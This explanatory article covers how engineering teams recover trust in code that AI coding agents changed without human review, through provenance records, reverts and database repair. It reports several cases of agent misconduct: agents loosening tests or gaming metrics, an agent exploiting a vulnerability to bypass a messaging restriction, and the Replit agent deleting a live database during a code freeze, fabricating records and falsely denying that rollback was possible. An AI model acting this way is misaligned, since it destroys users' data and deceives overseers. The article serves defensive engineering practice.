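# Restoring trust in a codebase after AI agents have changed it without review

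## What an unreviewed change is and what it puts in doubt

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and commits code (adds it to a project's recorded history) over many steps, without a person approving each one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. An unreviewed change is one that entered a team's shared code without a person examining it. Programmers made such changes long before agents existed, but agents make them fast enough that a team can end up running software whose contents nobody on the team knows. The team then needs a new reason to trust that software, and engineers disagree about what that reason should be.

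### How code normally earns trust

Most teams keep their code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores the history of every file. The history is made up of commits, each a recorded set of changes with an author, a time and a message. The system can compute a diff, a line-by-line list of the differences between any two versions. It can also make a revert, a new commit that undoes an earlier one while keeping both in the history. A team can use these tools to trace and undo changes, but they don't ensure that the code is good.

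Code review supplies some of that assurance. A programmer who has finished a piece of work opens a pull request, a proposal to merge commits into the shared code, and a colleague reads the diff, asks questions, and approves the request or sends it back. Besides catching defects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, the training of newcomers, awareness of what the rest of the team is doing, and governance as purposes of review. Review takes attention, so the size of a change matters a great deal. Google's guide for its own engineers, which Advinans' *Small CLs* reproduces, gives 100 lines as usually a reasonable size for one change and 1,000 as usually too large.

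An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected. A server typically runs the whole suite of tests on each pull request and marks the request as passing or failing. After the pull request is merged, the team deploys the merged version by putting it on the machines that serve its users. The gap between merging and deployment can be very short. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company that deployed 232 times in 126 days.

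Together these steps work rather like a proof by induction. The team had reason to trust yesterday's version, somebody read today's diff, and the tests passed, so the team has reason to trust today's version. An unreviewed change breaks this argument for the version it enters and every later one, even if a colleague reads all the later changes with care.

### How agents' changes get past review

Sometimes no person reviews a change before it is merged. GitHub has a setting that merges a pull request automatically once "all required reviews and status checks pass" (GitHub, *Automatically merging a pull request*). *Auto-merge GitHub Pull Requests After GitHub Actions Pass* (Zonca, 2025) gives instructions for the setting and marks the reviewer's approval as optional. If a team doesn't require approval, passing tests are enough for the change to be merged.

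Some teams choose not to require human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months, with Codex writing all of it. Three engineers, later seven, got through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review is optional, agents do almost all the reviewing, and Codex often merges its own work. Single runs regularly last six hours or more, often while the engineers sleep. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He grants that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low throughput, and that nobody yet knows how the architecture of such a system holds up over years.

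In other cases a person approves the change without reading it. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* shows a merged pull request titled "stuff", with no description, that added 1,295,537 lines and removed 301,166. The only comment was "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), from the nominal reviewer.

Changes also go unreviewed because there is too much code to read. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, between February and May 2026. One recalled that a week's commits used to come to a few hundred lines and now come to 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it", the interviewee said, and people had started to give up. At Google's recommended change size, that is 100 to 200 changes a week. Another interviewee described a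 growing backlog of pull requests, and a third reported that AI-generated code at one organisation had gone from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) cite the first interviewee's account as one reason why teams need controls besides line-by-line reading.

The figure is one person's recollection, though, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so it shows what can happen but not what is typical. The typical agent commit seems to be small. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined a random sample of 790 commits by Claude Code. They typically added about 70 lines, though the largest added 1.6 million. A reviewer could read most of these one at a time, but review is difficult because agents make so many commits and a few are too large for anyone to read.

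Estimates of how often agents' changes go unreviewed vary widely. In public projects on GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71.08% of agent pull requests received a review, but that agents were the only reviewers in 57.63% of those cases, so about 70% of all agent pull requests had no recorded human review. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests (79.1%) showed neither a round of feedback nor any commit by a reviewer.

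These studies use different samples and count different things, and none of them can measure whether someone read a change. Someone may study a diff closely and leave no comment, or type "lgtm" without opening it. So a team can't determine from approval marks which of its own changes went unreviewed, and has to ask its members what they read.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a team leaves a coding agent running on its main product for nine nights, with automatic merging switched on. The agent makes 140 commits, which change 38,000 lines in 410 files. It rewrites 60 test files. It also adds three dependencies (packages of outside code that the product now needs to run) and runs two database migrations (scripts that change the structure of the stored data and sometimes the data too). Nobody reads any of these changes. By the time the team notices, people have added 12 commits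 on top.

The last trusted version is the most recent state of the code that the team has grounds to rely on. In this invented case, it is the version from the evening before the first night. The current version adds the agent's 140 commits and 12 human ones. The average agent commit touches about 270 lines, which is not extreme. The human commits pose a different problem, because their authors wrote them against unchecked code and may have relied on behaviour that the agent introduced.

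### Three questions the team can no longer answer

The team needs to know what changed, whether it works, and whether anyone understands it.

The diff between the two versions shows every change to the files. It doesn't show how the two migrations altered the contents of the database, or why any of the changes were made. A commit's listed author can also be misleading. In the repository that *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* describes, the agent commits under the engineer's name. Of 1,019 commits, 293 carry a label naming an AI tool as co-author, but only two of the five developers use the label, so 29% is a lower bound on the agent's share. An agent built the first version of the same codebase on another platform, and the code was then imported in a single commit of about 241,000 lines, which doesn't include the steps that led to them.

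The reasons for a change can be lost within a day, even when the person in charge cares about keeping them. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, maintains a map of her own project's design decisions with a tool she built. In *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), she describes an evening of AI-assisted work in which she made more than 20 commits and recorded none of them in the map. The next day, a check of recent commits against the map found a decision that contradicted one recorded there. A collaborator who joined that day and read the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

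A team normally uses its test suite as an oracle, a way to tell correct results from incorrect ones. In the invented example, the agent rewrote 60 of the test files, so a passing run may show only that the agent's code agrees with the agent's tests. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) points out that when an agent changes how the software behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match, the tests can't show whether all those updates were necessary. Tests the agent didn't change are limited too, because people write tests only for failures they think of. Osmani gives the example of an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when the user drags it, which nobody had thought to test for.

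A team can lose its understanding of a codebase while everything still runs. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that moved fast until week eight, when simple changes began breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked further, she found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Willison (2026), a programmer, reports something similar from projects where he prompted an AI to write whole features and didn't review them. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. People disagree about whether a team needs to understand code that works.

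Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a team might establish with near certainty that its software works and still have nobody who could change it safely.

### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team has and the code that someone on the team understands. Many writers call it cognitive debt. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe shipping immature code now in exchange for slower work later. That became known as technical debt, which is a property of the code itself, whereas comprehension debt depends on whether anyone on the team understands the code.

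Technical debt and comprehension debt can move in opposite directions. An old, tangled module may carry heavy technical debt but almost no comprehension debt if the person who wrote it still works at the company, whereas an agent can produce tidy code that no one has ever read. Storey suspects that AI tools may reduce technical debt, because they are good at cleaning up code, while speeding up the loss of understanding. She adds a third kind, intent debt, for goals and reasons that nobody wrote down, and warns that these are sometimes impossible to recover. Developers can notice technical debt through slow builds and tangled dependencies. With comprehension debt, in Osmani's account, the code looks clean and the tests pass, so the team feels confident until it has to change something.

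Some researchers use "cognitive debt" for a decline in one person's mental engagement or skill, while Storey uses it for a decline in a whole team's shared understanding. Researchers also disagree about whether people know they are accumulating this kind of debt. Lyu and colleagues reserve "comprehension debt" for understanding that a team knowingly puts off; one of their interviewees said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code". Osmani thinks it mostly builds up unintentionally, over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine. Storey allows for both. The difference matters for recovery, because a team that put off understanding on purpose probably has some idea where the unread code is.

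*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, uses a narrower definition. It measures the gap against the understanding the team needs for its present and future work. The plain definition counts all 38,000 lines in the invented example as debt on the first morning, while this one counts only the parts that someone will have to change, explain or make decisions about, which could be much less.

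### What may have gone wrong

The agent's changes may be fine. If they aren't, how they went wrong affects which evidence the team can still use.

The most ordinary case is an honest error, where the agent attempted its assigned task and got it wrong. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing called, because the agent had not removed the old implementation. If tests that the agent did not change still pass, they are decent evidence that the code is free of such faults.

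In a shortcut, by contrast, the agent makes a check pass without doing what the check was meant to ensure, for instance by loosening a test until the faulty code gets through. Another interviewee described a model that had learned the scoring rules of a popular metric, so it scored highly but produced terrible results. If the agent may have taken a shortcut, passing a check that it could edit or game is much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

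A change outside the agent's authority is one that nobody gave it permission to make, whether or not the result works. In one case from Lyu and colleagues' interviews, an agent in a production system spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. The effects of such a change may be outside the repository, in a database or on another machine, where no diff will show them.

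These categories are not always easy to tell apart. In another incident from the same interviews, several thousand sub-agents ran out of room for their instructions, lost them, and deleted a user's home directory. Nobody had authorised the deletion, but the cause looks more like error than defiance. A diff often doesn't show the cause. If a test is missing from one of the 60 rewritten test files in the invented example, the agent may have removed it because it was obsolete or because it was the one test the agent's code failed.

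### Six views on what to do next

- Reconstruct the record first, and work out which agent, session and instruction produced each change before deciding what to do with any of it.
- Go back to the last trusted version, and let later work in again only once there is a reason to trust it.
- Have people read the changes, until someone can vouch for every part that matters.
- Test the software's behaviour from outside, with checks that the agent could neither see nor alter.
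- Have other agents audit the code, in separate sessions and with instructions to assume that the changes are wrong.
- Prove the code correct, by writing down precisely what it must do and having a machine check a proof that it does so.

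## Finding out what changed from the record

People who start with the record argue that a team has to list the changes before it can judge them. A test result or a colleague's approval applies to one version of the code, so the team first has to know which version it is running, how that differs from the last trusted version, and where the differences came from. The team can look most of this up if it kept a provenance record while its agents worked, which is evidence of which agent, model, session and instruction produced a given change. Otherwise, it has to piece the history together from whatever the agents left behind, and some of that history will be missing.

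### Securing the evidence

The team should stop the agents, switch off automatic merging, and copy everything before cleaning up. In the book-length review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends keeping the working directory of a failed attempt, including uncommitted edits, logs, test output and a record of which version the agent started from. If the team deletes the workspace and asks the same model to try again, it loses the evidence of what went wrong. The second attempt may also repeat an external action, such as sending a message, that the first had already completed.

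Agent logs can contain secrets, so the team should limit who can open the copies and replace any credential that turns up. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the logs of 45 coding-agent sessions and found strings resembling passwords or access tokens in 16 of them. Agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. The team should also copy the logs in full. A tool that read only the first 2 MiB of each log would have missed 48.1% of the data, because a few long sessions held much of it.

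Next the team identifies the last trusted version by its Git commit hash, a short code that Git computes from the commit's contents and the previous commit's hash. The team should record this hash outside the repository, because a branch name can later point to a different commit. The team should also check that the agent started from that version. Jarmak describes a controller program that gave several agents the wrong starting version. An automatic check blocked one commit, but other work had already begun.

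### Comparing the versions directly

The team can now diff the current version against the last trusted one. It should work from the files rather than the commit messages or any summary of the work, since the agent wrote those.

Jarmak retells a practitioner's story in which an agent resumed a task after an earlier attempt had changed nothing. That attempt had left a nearly finished task list and a working directory with no pending edits, so it looked like the work had been committed. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, again without changing anything. The clues agreed, but they all came from the same failed attempt. Comparing the starting and ending versions would have immediately shown that nothing had changed. This is a single anecdote, but Khan and K S measured a milder form of the same problem and found that 40 of 3,548 edits that agents requested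 never succeeded. A log that counts an edit when the agent requests it would list all 40 as made.

An end-to-end diff omits anything the agent changed and later changed back. Suppose in the invented example the agent disabled a permission check on the third night and restored it on the fifth. The diff would show neither change, yet customers may have used the unprotected version for two days. So the team should also list every file that any of the 140 commits touched and check those missing from the final diff.

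Many important changes are outside the program's source files, and the team should list them separately:

- Dependencies, including the exact version of each package and the further packages it brings in.
- Build scripts and the settings of the test server, since a change there can alter what counts as passing. (A compromised build tool could alter the program without touching its source at all.)
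- Permissions, access tokens and accounts that the agent created or widened.
- Database schemas, meaning the structure of the stored data. Jarmak advises reading the structure from the database itself and testing the migration on an isolated copy.
- Cloud configuration, which the team should read back from the provider.
- The agent's own instruction files.

The last of these is easy to forget. Coding agents read standing instructions from files in the repository, and an agent that edits them on the second night spends the next seven working under instructions nobody approved. Teams seem to manage these files loosely. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, studied 6,145 of them from 10,008 public repositories and found that 58% had only one commit. About 10% were exact copies of files in independent repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions,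 though Madatha treats that figure as only indicative because the program that searched for such limits was fragile.

Even this list will miss some effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that an agent's tests may have called outside services, or one of its commands may have exposed a secret, before anyone merged the code. The team has to look for such effects in the session logs and the services' records.

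### Working out who wrote each commit

Tracing each change to the agent session that produced it helps because mistakes tend to have a common source. If an agent got the billing rules wrong in one session, the team will want to see everything else it wrote in that session.

The closest thing to a standard way of marking agents' work is the co-author trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that begins "Co-authored-by". Programmers already used it to credit each other. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes that GitHub recommends the trailer and that agents vary its capitalisation. The study searched for agents' names among authors and co-authors and found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), some agents instead appear as the commit's author, some add another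 line such as "Generated by: Claude", and some leave no mark.

No one has to keep the marks that credit AI agents. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, that Cursor lets them turn off its commit trailer, and that Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

Nobody can count the unmarked commits, so it is hard to say how widely people use the marks. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories. In their October 2025 data, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of these. Almost all the rest were under somebody else's name, with a mark in the commit message. In later data, they found 21,078 projects with Claude's configuration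 files, but only 63.6% of those also had commits marked as Claude's. People on some of the other projects may have installed the tool and never used it to commit, so the gap is at best a rough guide to how much work goes unmarked.

One project allows a proper count of how often the record identifies AI-written code, because language models wrote all of its code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) carried any sign of an agent. In the early months, the agents ran on the researchers' own machines and used their Git credentials, so Git recorded the researchers as authors. This was unintentional. The project hadn't set up separate accounts yet, which is probably how most teams begin.

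Horikawa and colleagues conclude that scoring unmarked commits by style can help a team decide what to review first but can't replace attribution recorded at the time. In a study of 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, they removed the marks that identified agents and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. Given a random agent commit and a random human one, the best program rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time, mostly because agents write long messages. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, against 10 for people. But marked agent commits made up only about 6% of the test data, and at that share no more than a third of the commits the programs flagged came from agents.

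Session logs are a better source if they survive. The team should match them to commits by content, because timing is unreliable. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which the later session read a file that the earlier one had written. The typical gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days, and a rule that linked sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other ending found only six of the pairs.

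Anyone with sufficient access can also rewrite Git's history by editing a commit, merging several into one, or replacing a whole branch with a different sequence of commits. The author and date on a commit are just text that the committing program supplies. After a rewrite, Git normally keeps the old commits for some weeks on the machine where it happened, which is another reason to preserve the agent's machine before cleaning it up.

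### Finding the commit behind a fault

If the team already knows of a fault, it can find the commit that introduced it without reading all 140. It needs a test that passes on the last trusted version and fails after the agent's final commit. It then runs the test on the version halfway between. If the test fails there, the faulty commit is in the first half of the range. Otherwise, it is in the second half. Repeating this halves the remaining candidates each time, so 140 commits need at most eight runs. The `git bisect` command automates the search.

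The method assumes that the fault stayed once it appeared, that every intermediate version runs, and that the test always gives the right answer. The second assumption may fail in the invented example, because a version from before either of the two migrations may not run against today's database. The team would need a copy of the data in the older structure. It should also keep the test outside the repository, because otherwise each step of the search could replace it with the agent's version from that point in the history.

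A single wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half of the commits, and later steps can't correct it. If each run has a 5% chance of error, all eight runs are right only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time, so about one search in three identifies the wrong commit. Unreliable results are a problem on test servers. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran 3.2% of builds on unchanged code and about two-thirds of those gave a different result at some point. Developers mostly rerun builds they already distrust, so the rate for all builds must be much lower, but it still makes sense to repeat the test at each step.

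The search also ends at a commit, which could be a thousand lines long if the team's settings combine each pull request into one commit before merging.

### What a provenance record holds

Most of this investigation is necessary only because nobody kept an adequate record. For each attempt at a task, Jarmak would store the task, the workspace or branch, the starting version, the commands the agent ran, the tests it observed, and the final version if there is one. Each decision on whether to accept a change would get its own record, listing the exact version being judged, the version of the checking program, the environment it ran in, and the raw result. The outcome can be accepted, rejected or indeterminate. It is indeterminate if, for instance, the test server timed out, because the team has then learned nothing about the code.

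Someone who can edit such a record can also make it misleading, and that includes an agent with write access to its own logs. Hash chaining is the usual defence. Madatha traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta in 1991, and it now protects Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. In a chained log, each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

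hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Suppose a log has three entries, with invented and much shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session A edits the billing code | entry 1 | 3f |
| 2 | Tests run, two fail | 3f and entry 2 | b8 |
| 3 | Session A marks the task complete | b8 and entry 3 | 41 |

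If somebody changes entry 2 to "Tests run, all pass", anyone who recomputes its hash gets, say, e0 instead of b8. If the forger replaces b8 with e0, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depended on b8. The forger can recompute that hash too, which makes the log consistent again but changes its final hash. Detecting the forgery therefore depends on someone keeping a copy of the original final hash, 41, where the forger can't reach it. Git's history has the same structure, so a team that wrote down the hash of its last trusted version can detect any rewriting of the history before it.

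A chain can't show that an entry was true when a program wrote it, or that the program logged everything it should have.

### Evidence newer than the change

Khan and K S built a chained log of this kind for coding agents. Their system, Soei, watches an agent without interfering and separates the agent's claims from evidence that something happened. They argue that a record should let a team answer four questions about any change:

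- Which agent, session and model produced this exact version, and on whose instruction?
- What independent evidence shows that the change works, and is that evidence newer than the change?
- Can the team show that the record is complete and that nobody has altered it, and can it replay the events?
- Did any sensitive data enter the record or leave the machine?

The second question contains the most useful rule for recovery. In Soei, a task counts as verified only if a check ran after the last edit and covered the files in question, and any later edit cancels that status. Jarmak likewise never carries a pass over from one version to the next, however small the difference. In the invented example, suppose the full test suite passed at the end of the ninth night. People have since added 12 commits, so that result doesn't guarantee that the current version would pass, and the team must rerun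 the tests before considering whether they are any good.

To see how often agents skip this step, Khan and K S ran Soei on the 45 sessions, which were all the logs of Copilot's agent mode on the first author's computer from April to October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 episodes involved edits to code. They then used a set of rules to detect any check after the last edit, such as a test, a build, or a run of the changed program. By these rules, 25.1% of the episodes had no such check. The first author inspected 30 episodes labelled unverified and 30 labelled verified, and found the label right in 25 of the unverified and 29 of the verified. Correcting for those error rates puts the share of episodes with no check after the last edit at about 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 to-do items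 that the agent made edits for and then marked complete, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the mark.

I'd treat "one in four" as a rough figure even for this developer, since the same person supplied the sessions and judged the labels. It could be too high because the logs omit anything the developer tested by hand. It could also be too low because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as verification. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests; agents mostly just ran what they had changed.

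Keeping such a record takes little storage or computing time. Soei's log of the whole period took up 15 MB, a fifth of the size of the raw logs, and a laptop could verify the chain in a third of a second. When the researchers altered one entry in the middle, verification detected it, though that is the easiest kind of tampering to detect. To keep secrets out, Soei stores no prompts, messages or command text, so it can identify the session behind a change but can't show what anyone asked the agent to do. A team that wants the reasons still needs the raw logs, which contain passwords.

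### Linking lines to reasons

The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of code. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also records why the code changed. The agent writes a program, creates tests for it, runs them, and repairs whatever fails, for up to six rounds. When a repair changes a snippet, the system stores the old snippet, the test that failed, the failure message, the round, and the model's explanation. In one example, a repair adds a check for negative input to a program that prints Fibonacci numbers, and a reader who points at that check sees the failed test that led to it.

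The team tried this on 30 small tasks, with one model writing the code and another the tests. On average, 30% of snippets had a repair in their history. The other 70% were unchanged from the first draft, so the record contains no specific reason for them. Some tests expected the wrong output, and in such a case the history would connect a line to a bad reason. All the tasks were single-file Python programs, much smaller than a change to 410 files, and the method can't be applied to code that an agent has already written without it.

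### Whether a record is enough

Even a perfect record doesn't show whether a change was right, because an agent can log, sign and chain every step of a bad decision. Shi and DiFranzo go further, arguing that observability can become a substitute for accountability, in which an organisation collects detailed logs, feels in control, and leaves its users to discover the errors when it is too late to intervene. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems to see which safeguards a reader could identify. Logs or other monitoring were clear in 37, a checker independent of the agent in only four, and a way to undo or repair the agent's actions in two. One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have safeguards that the documents don't mention. Still, the large gap fits the suspicion that logging gets built first because it is easiest.

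Defenders of the record mostly accept that it doesn't prove the code is correct. Khan and K S say that "verified" in their system means only that a check ran. But they argue that the other methods depend on the record, because without it a team can't tell which version a test result belongs to or whether a reviewer saw the final code. They add that nobody can create this evidence afterwards, so a team should start recording before it gives agents more freedom.

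I think this is convincing as advice for next time, but less so for a team whose record already has many gaps. Somebody has to check the 38,000 lines in the invented example whether the agent or a colleague wrote them, so spending days attributing every commit may not change what the team does next. The direct comparison and the list of changes outside the source are still worth making, because they take little effort and the team can use them to see what it has to check. Beyond that, I'd reconstruct the history only to trace a known fault, or where the agent may have acted on something outside the repository and its logs are the only evidence left.

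## Going back to the last trusted version

A team that can identify its last trusted version can return to it before finding out what the agent did. Supporters of this approach argue that a team shouldn't keep running software it can't vouch for while it investigates. Going back can take minutes. Nobody has to understand the agent's changes or trust its description of them, because the team sets all of that work aside. The team also gets back its tests as they were before the agent could edit them.

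The team may also lose little by going back. Git can keep the undone commits, so the team can bring back the good ones later. An agent that wrote something in nine nights can probably write it again, this time in pieces small enough for someone to read. Lopopolo defended merging agents' work without human review by arguing that corrections take little effort. If he is right, a team can also discard a doubtful week of that work without losing much.

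Going back to the last trusted version works best when the agent's changes are recent and affect only code. It gets harder as people build on the agent's work, and it doesn't restore stored data or reverse anything the software has already done to the outside world.

### Undoing commits

A reset moves a branch back to an earlier commit and drops every later commit from it, whereas a revert undoes their changes but keeps the commits in the history. Resetting gives a tidier history, but anyone who had already copied the branch still has the agent's commits and can accidentally merge them back in. DevToolbox's *Git Revert a Merge Commit* therefore advises against resetting a branch that other people or a test server may have copied. Reverting also preserves evidence of what the agent did, and Git's manual strongly recommends recording the reason for each revert.

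Merges take more care to revert. If an agent worked on a side branch and the team merged the whole branch into the shared code, the merge commit has two parents, one on each line of history, so the team has to tell Git which line to keep (`git revert -m 1` keeps the first). The revert removes the agent's changes from the files, but the merge stays in the history, as Git's creator, Linus Torvalds, explains in Git's *Revert a faulty merge*. If somebody later repairs the side branch and merges it again, Git brings in only the repairs, because it treats the original commits as already merged. According to Git's manual, reverting a merge declares that "you will never want the tree changes brought in by the merge". A team that does want them back has to revert the revert before merging the repaired branch.

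In the invented example, the team has 152 commits, 140 from the agent and 12 from people. If the history is a single line without merges, reverting all of them from newest to oldest causes no conflicts, since each revert starts from the files exactly as its commit left them. The team can get the same result faster with one new commit that returns the files to their state in the last trusted version. Both methods also remove the changes from the 12 human commits. The team can restore these with `git cherry-pick`, which applies the changes from one commit to a different version.

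Suppose a team goes back to the last trusted version and wants to reapply 12 later changes. Five touch only code that the agent never changed, so they apply without trouble. Another four change lines that the agent wrote. Git reports a conflict because those lines don't exist in the old version, and somebody has to redo the work by hand. The last three call a function that the agent added, but don't edit any of the agent's lines. Git reports no conflict for these, even though the function no longer exists. In many languages, the compiler would catch the error. In Python, it might not appear until the broken line runs for a customer.

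If the team suspects only one part of the product, it can restore a single file or directory. In the invented example, it might restore the billing code and keep the rest of the agent's work. This keeps many of the human commits, but it combines old and new code that nobody has run together. The old billing code may expect data in a form that the agent's other code no longer produces.

### Changing what customers run

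A team can protect its customers before it repairs the repository. If it keeps its old builds (the packaged programs it deploys), it can put the last trusted one back on its servers. This avoids conflicts and any build script that the agent has changed. Until it repairs the repository, the team has to block new deployments from the shared code, or the next one will bring the agent's changes back.

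A feature flag is a setting that switches part of a program on or off without a new deployment. Turning one off can be even faster, but paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* that someone must have built the flag in advance, because adding it during an outage requires the deployment the team is trying to avoid. A flag also controls only the code behind it. If the agent in the invented example put a new checkout page behind a flag and also rewrote the shared tax calculation, turning off the flag would hide the page but leave the tax change in place.

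Agents can also change the wrong flag. In *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, Rousseau (2026) describes an agent that moved his company, Rootly, from one flag system to another. At one point it changed the wrong flag in the wrong system. The code was correct and the tests passed, but a feature stayed broken for hours in the company's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, before anyone noticed.

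With staged release, a team deploys a new version to a few customers first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, according to paddo. Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to deploy everywhere. Stripe, which processes payments, deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%) for failing their checks, though paddo notes that Stripe didn't report how many were false alarms. Staged release limits how many customers a bad change reaches, but it can't help a team that has already released nine nights of unreviewed changes to every customer.

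### What happens to the database

Reverting a migration script removes it from the repository but does not change the database. The two migrations in the invented example show how much the type of change matters.

Suppose the first migration added a column for discount codes to the table of orders. The old program will usually ignore that column, so the team can leave it in place. But if the database requires every new order to include a value for the column, it will reject orders from the old program, which doesn't supply one. The team can fix that by making the column optional. It could also delete the column, but then it would lose every discount code recorded there since the migration.

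The second migration, at 2 a.m. on the sixth night, dropped a column of delivery notes from the customers table. The old program fails without that column. Migration tools often pair each script with one that reverses it, but here the agent wrote the reverse script too, so nobody has read it. That script can only create an empty column, and the notes survive only in a backup.

If the most recent backup from before the notes column was dropped is from midnight, restoring the whole database from it recovers the notes but loses every order placed since. It's better to restore the backup to a separate machine and copy only that column into the live database, matching customers by account number. This still loses any edits customers made to their notes between midnight and 2 a.m., and customers who joined after midnight will have no notes.

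Restoring the old code doesn't correct the data that the agent's code wrote. If the agent's code rounded tax wrongly for a week, those orders stay wrong. It may also have stored values the old program doesn't recognise, such as a new order status of "partly refunded". So the team should try the old version on a copy of today's data before deploying it. The usual way to keep a migration reversible, which paddo recommends, is to add the new structure, keep the old one working alongside it, and remove the old one only when the team is sure it won't need to go back.

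### What has no undo

The team can't undo some effects. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read. The team can refund a payment, but the refund is a second transaction, which can fail or arrive late. For effects like these, paddo advises writing the correcting transaction before anyone needs it. Similarly, the team can't take back a version of a mobile app that customers have already installed.

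If the agent committed a password, a revert removes it from the current files but leaves it in the history. A reset removes it from the branch, but not from copies that other people have made. The team therefore has to cancel the password, issue a new one, and check whether anyone used the old one. Similarly, the team may be able to withdraw a faulty package version from the public registry, but everyone who has installed it still has it, so the team has to publish a corrected version and warn them.

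Going back can even cause the program to repeat messages or payments it has already sent. Suppose a table in the invented example's database records which invoices have gone out. If the team restores that table from a week-old backup, the program may treat that week's invoices as unsent and send them again. The team should switch off outgoing messages and payments until it has compared the restored records with those of its email and payment providers.

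### The Replit deletion

An incident from July 2025 shows why a team shouldn't rely on an agent to say whether recovery is possible. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a code freeze, or a halt to all changes. Lemkin said that it also fabricated reports and user data. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data then lies*, from the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, puts the loss at records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and the invented accounts at about 4,000.

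When Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A language model generates a confession the same way it generates any other text, so this one is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every saved version. Lemkin tried the rollback and got his data back. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", he wrote on 19 July, in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says instead that he recovered the data manually, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says that he couldn't roll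 back the changes. Lemkin's own post is the better evidence, and Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, also credited the service's saved checkpoints in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*.

Purvis attributed the false claim to hallucination and said that Replit had since made the agent search the company's documentation before answering. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, he announced changes that included automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

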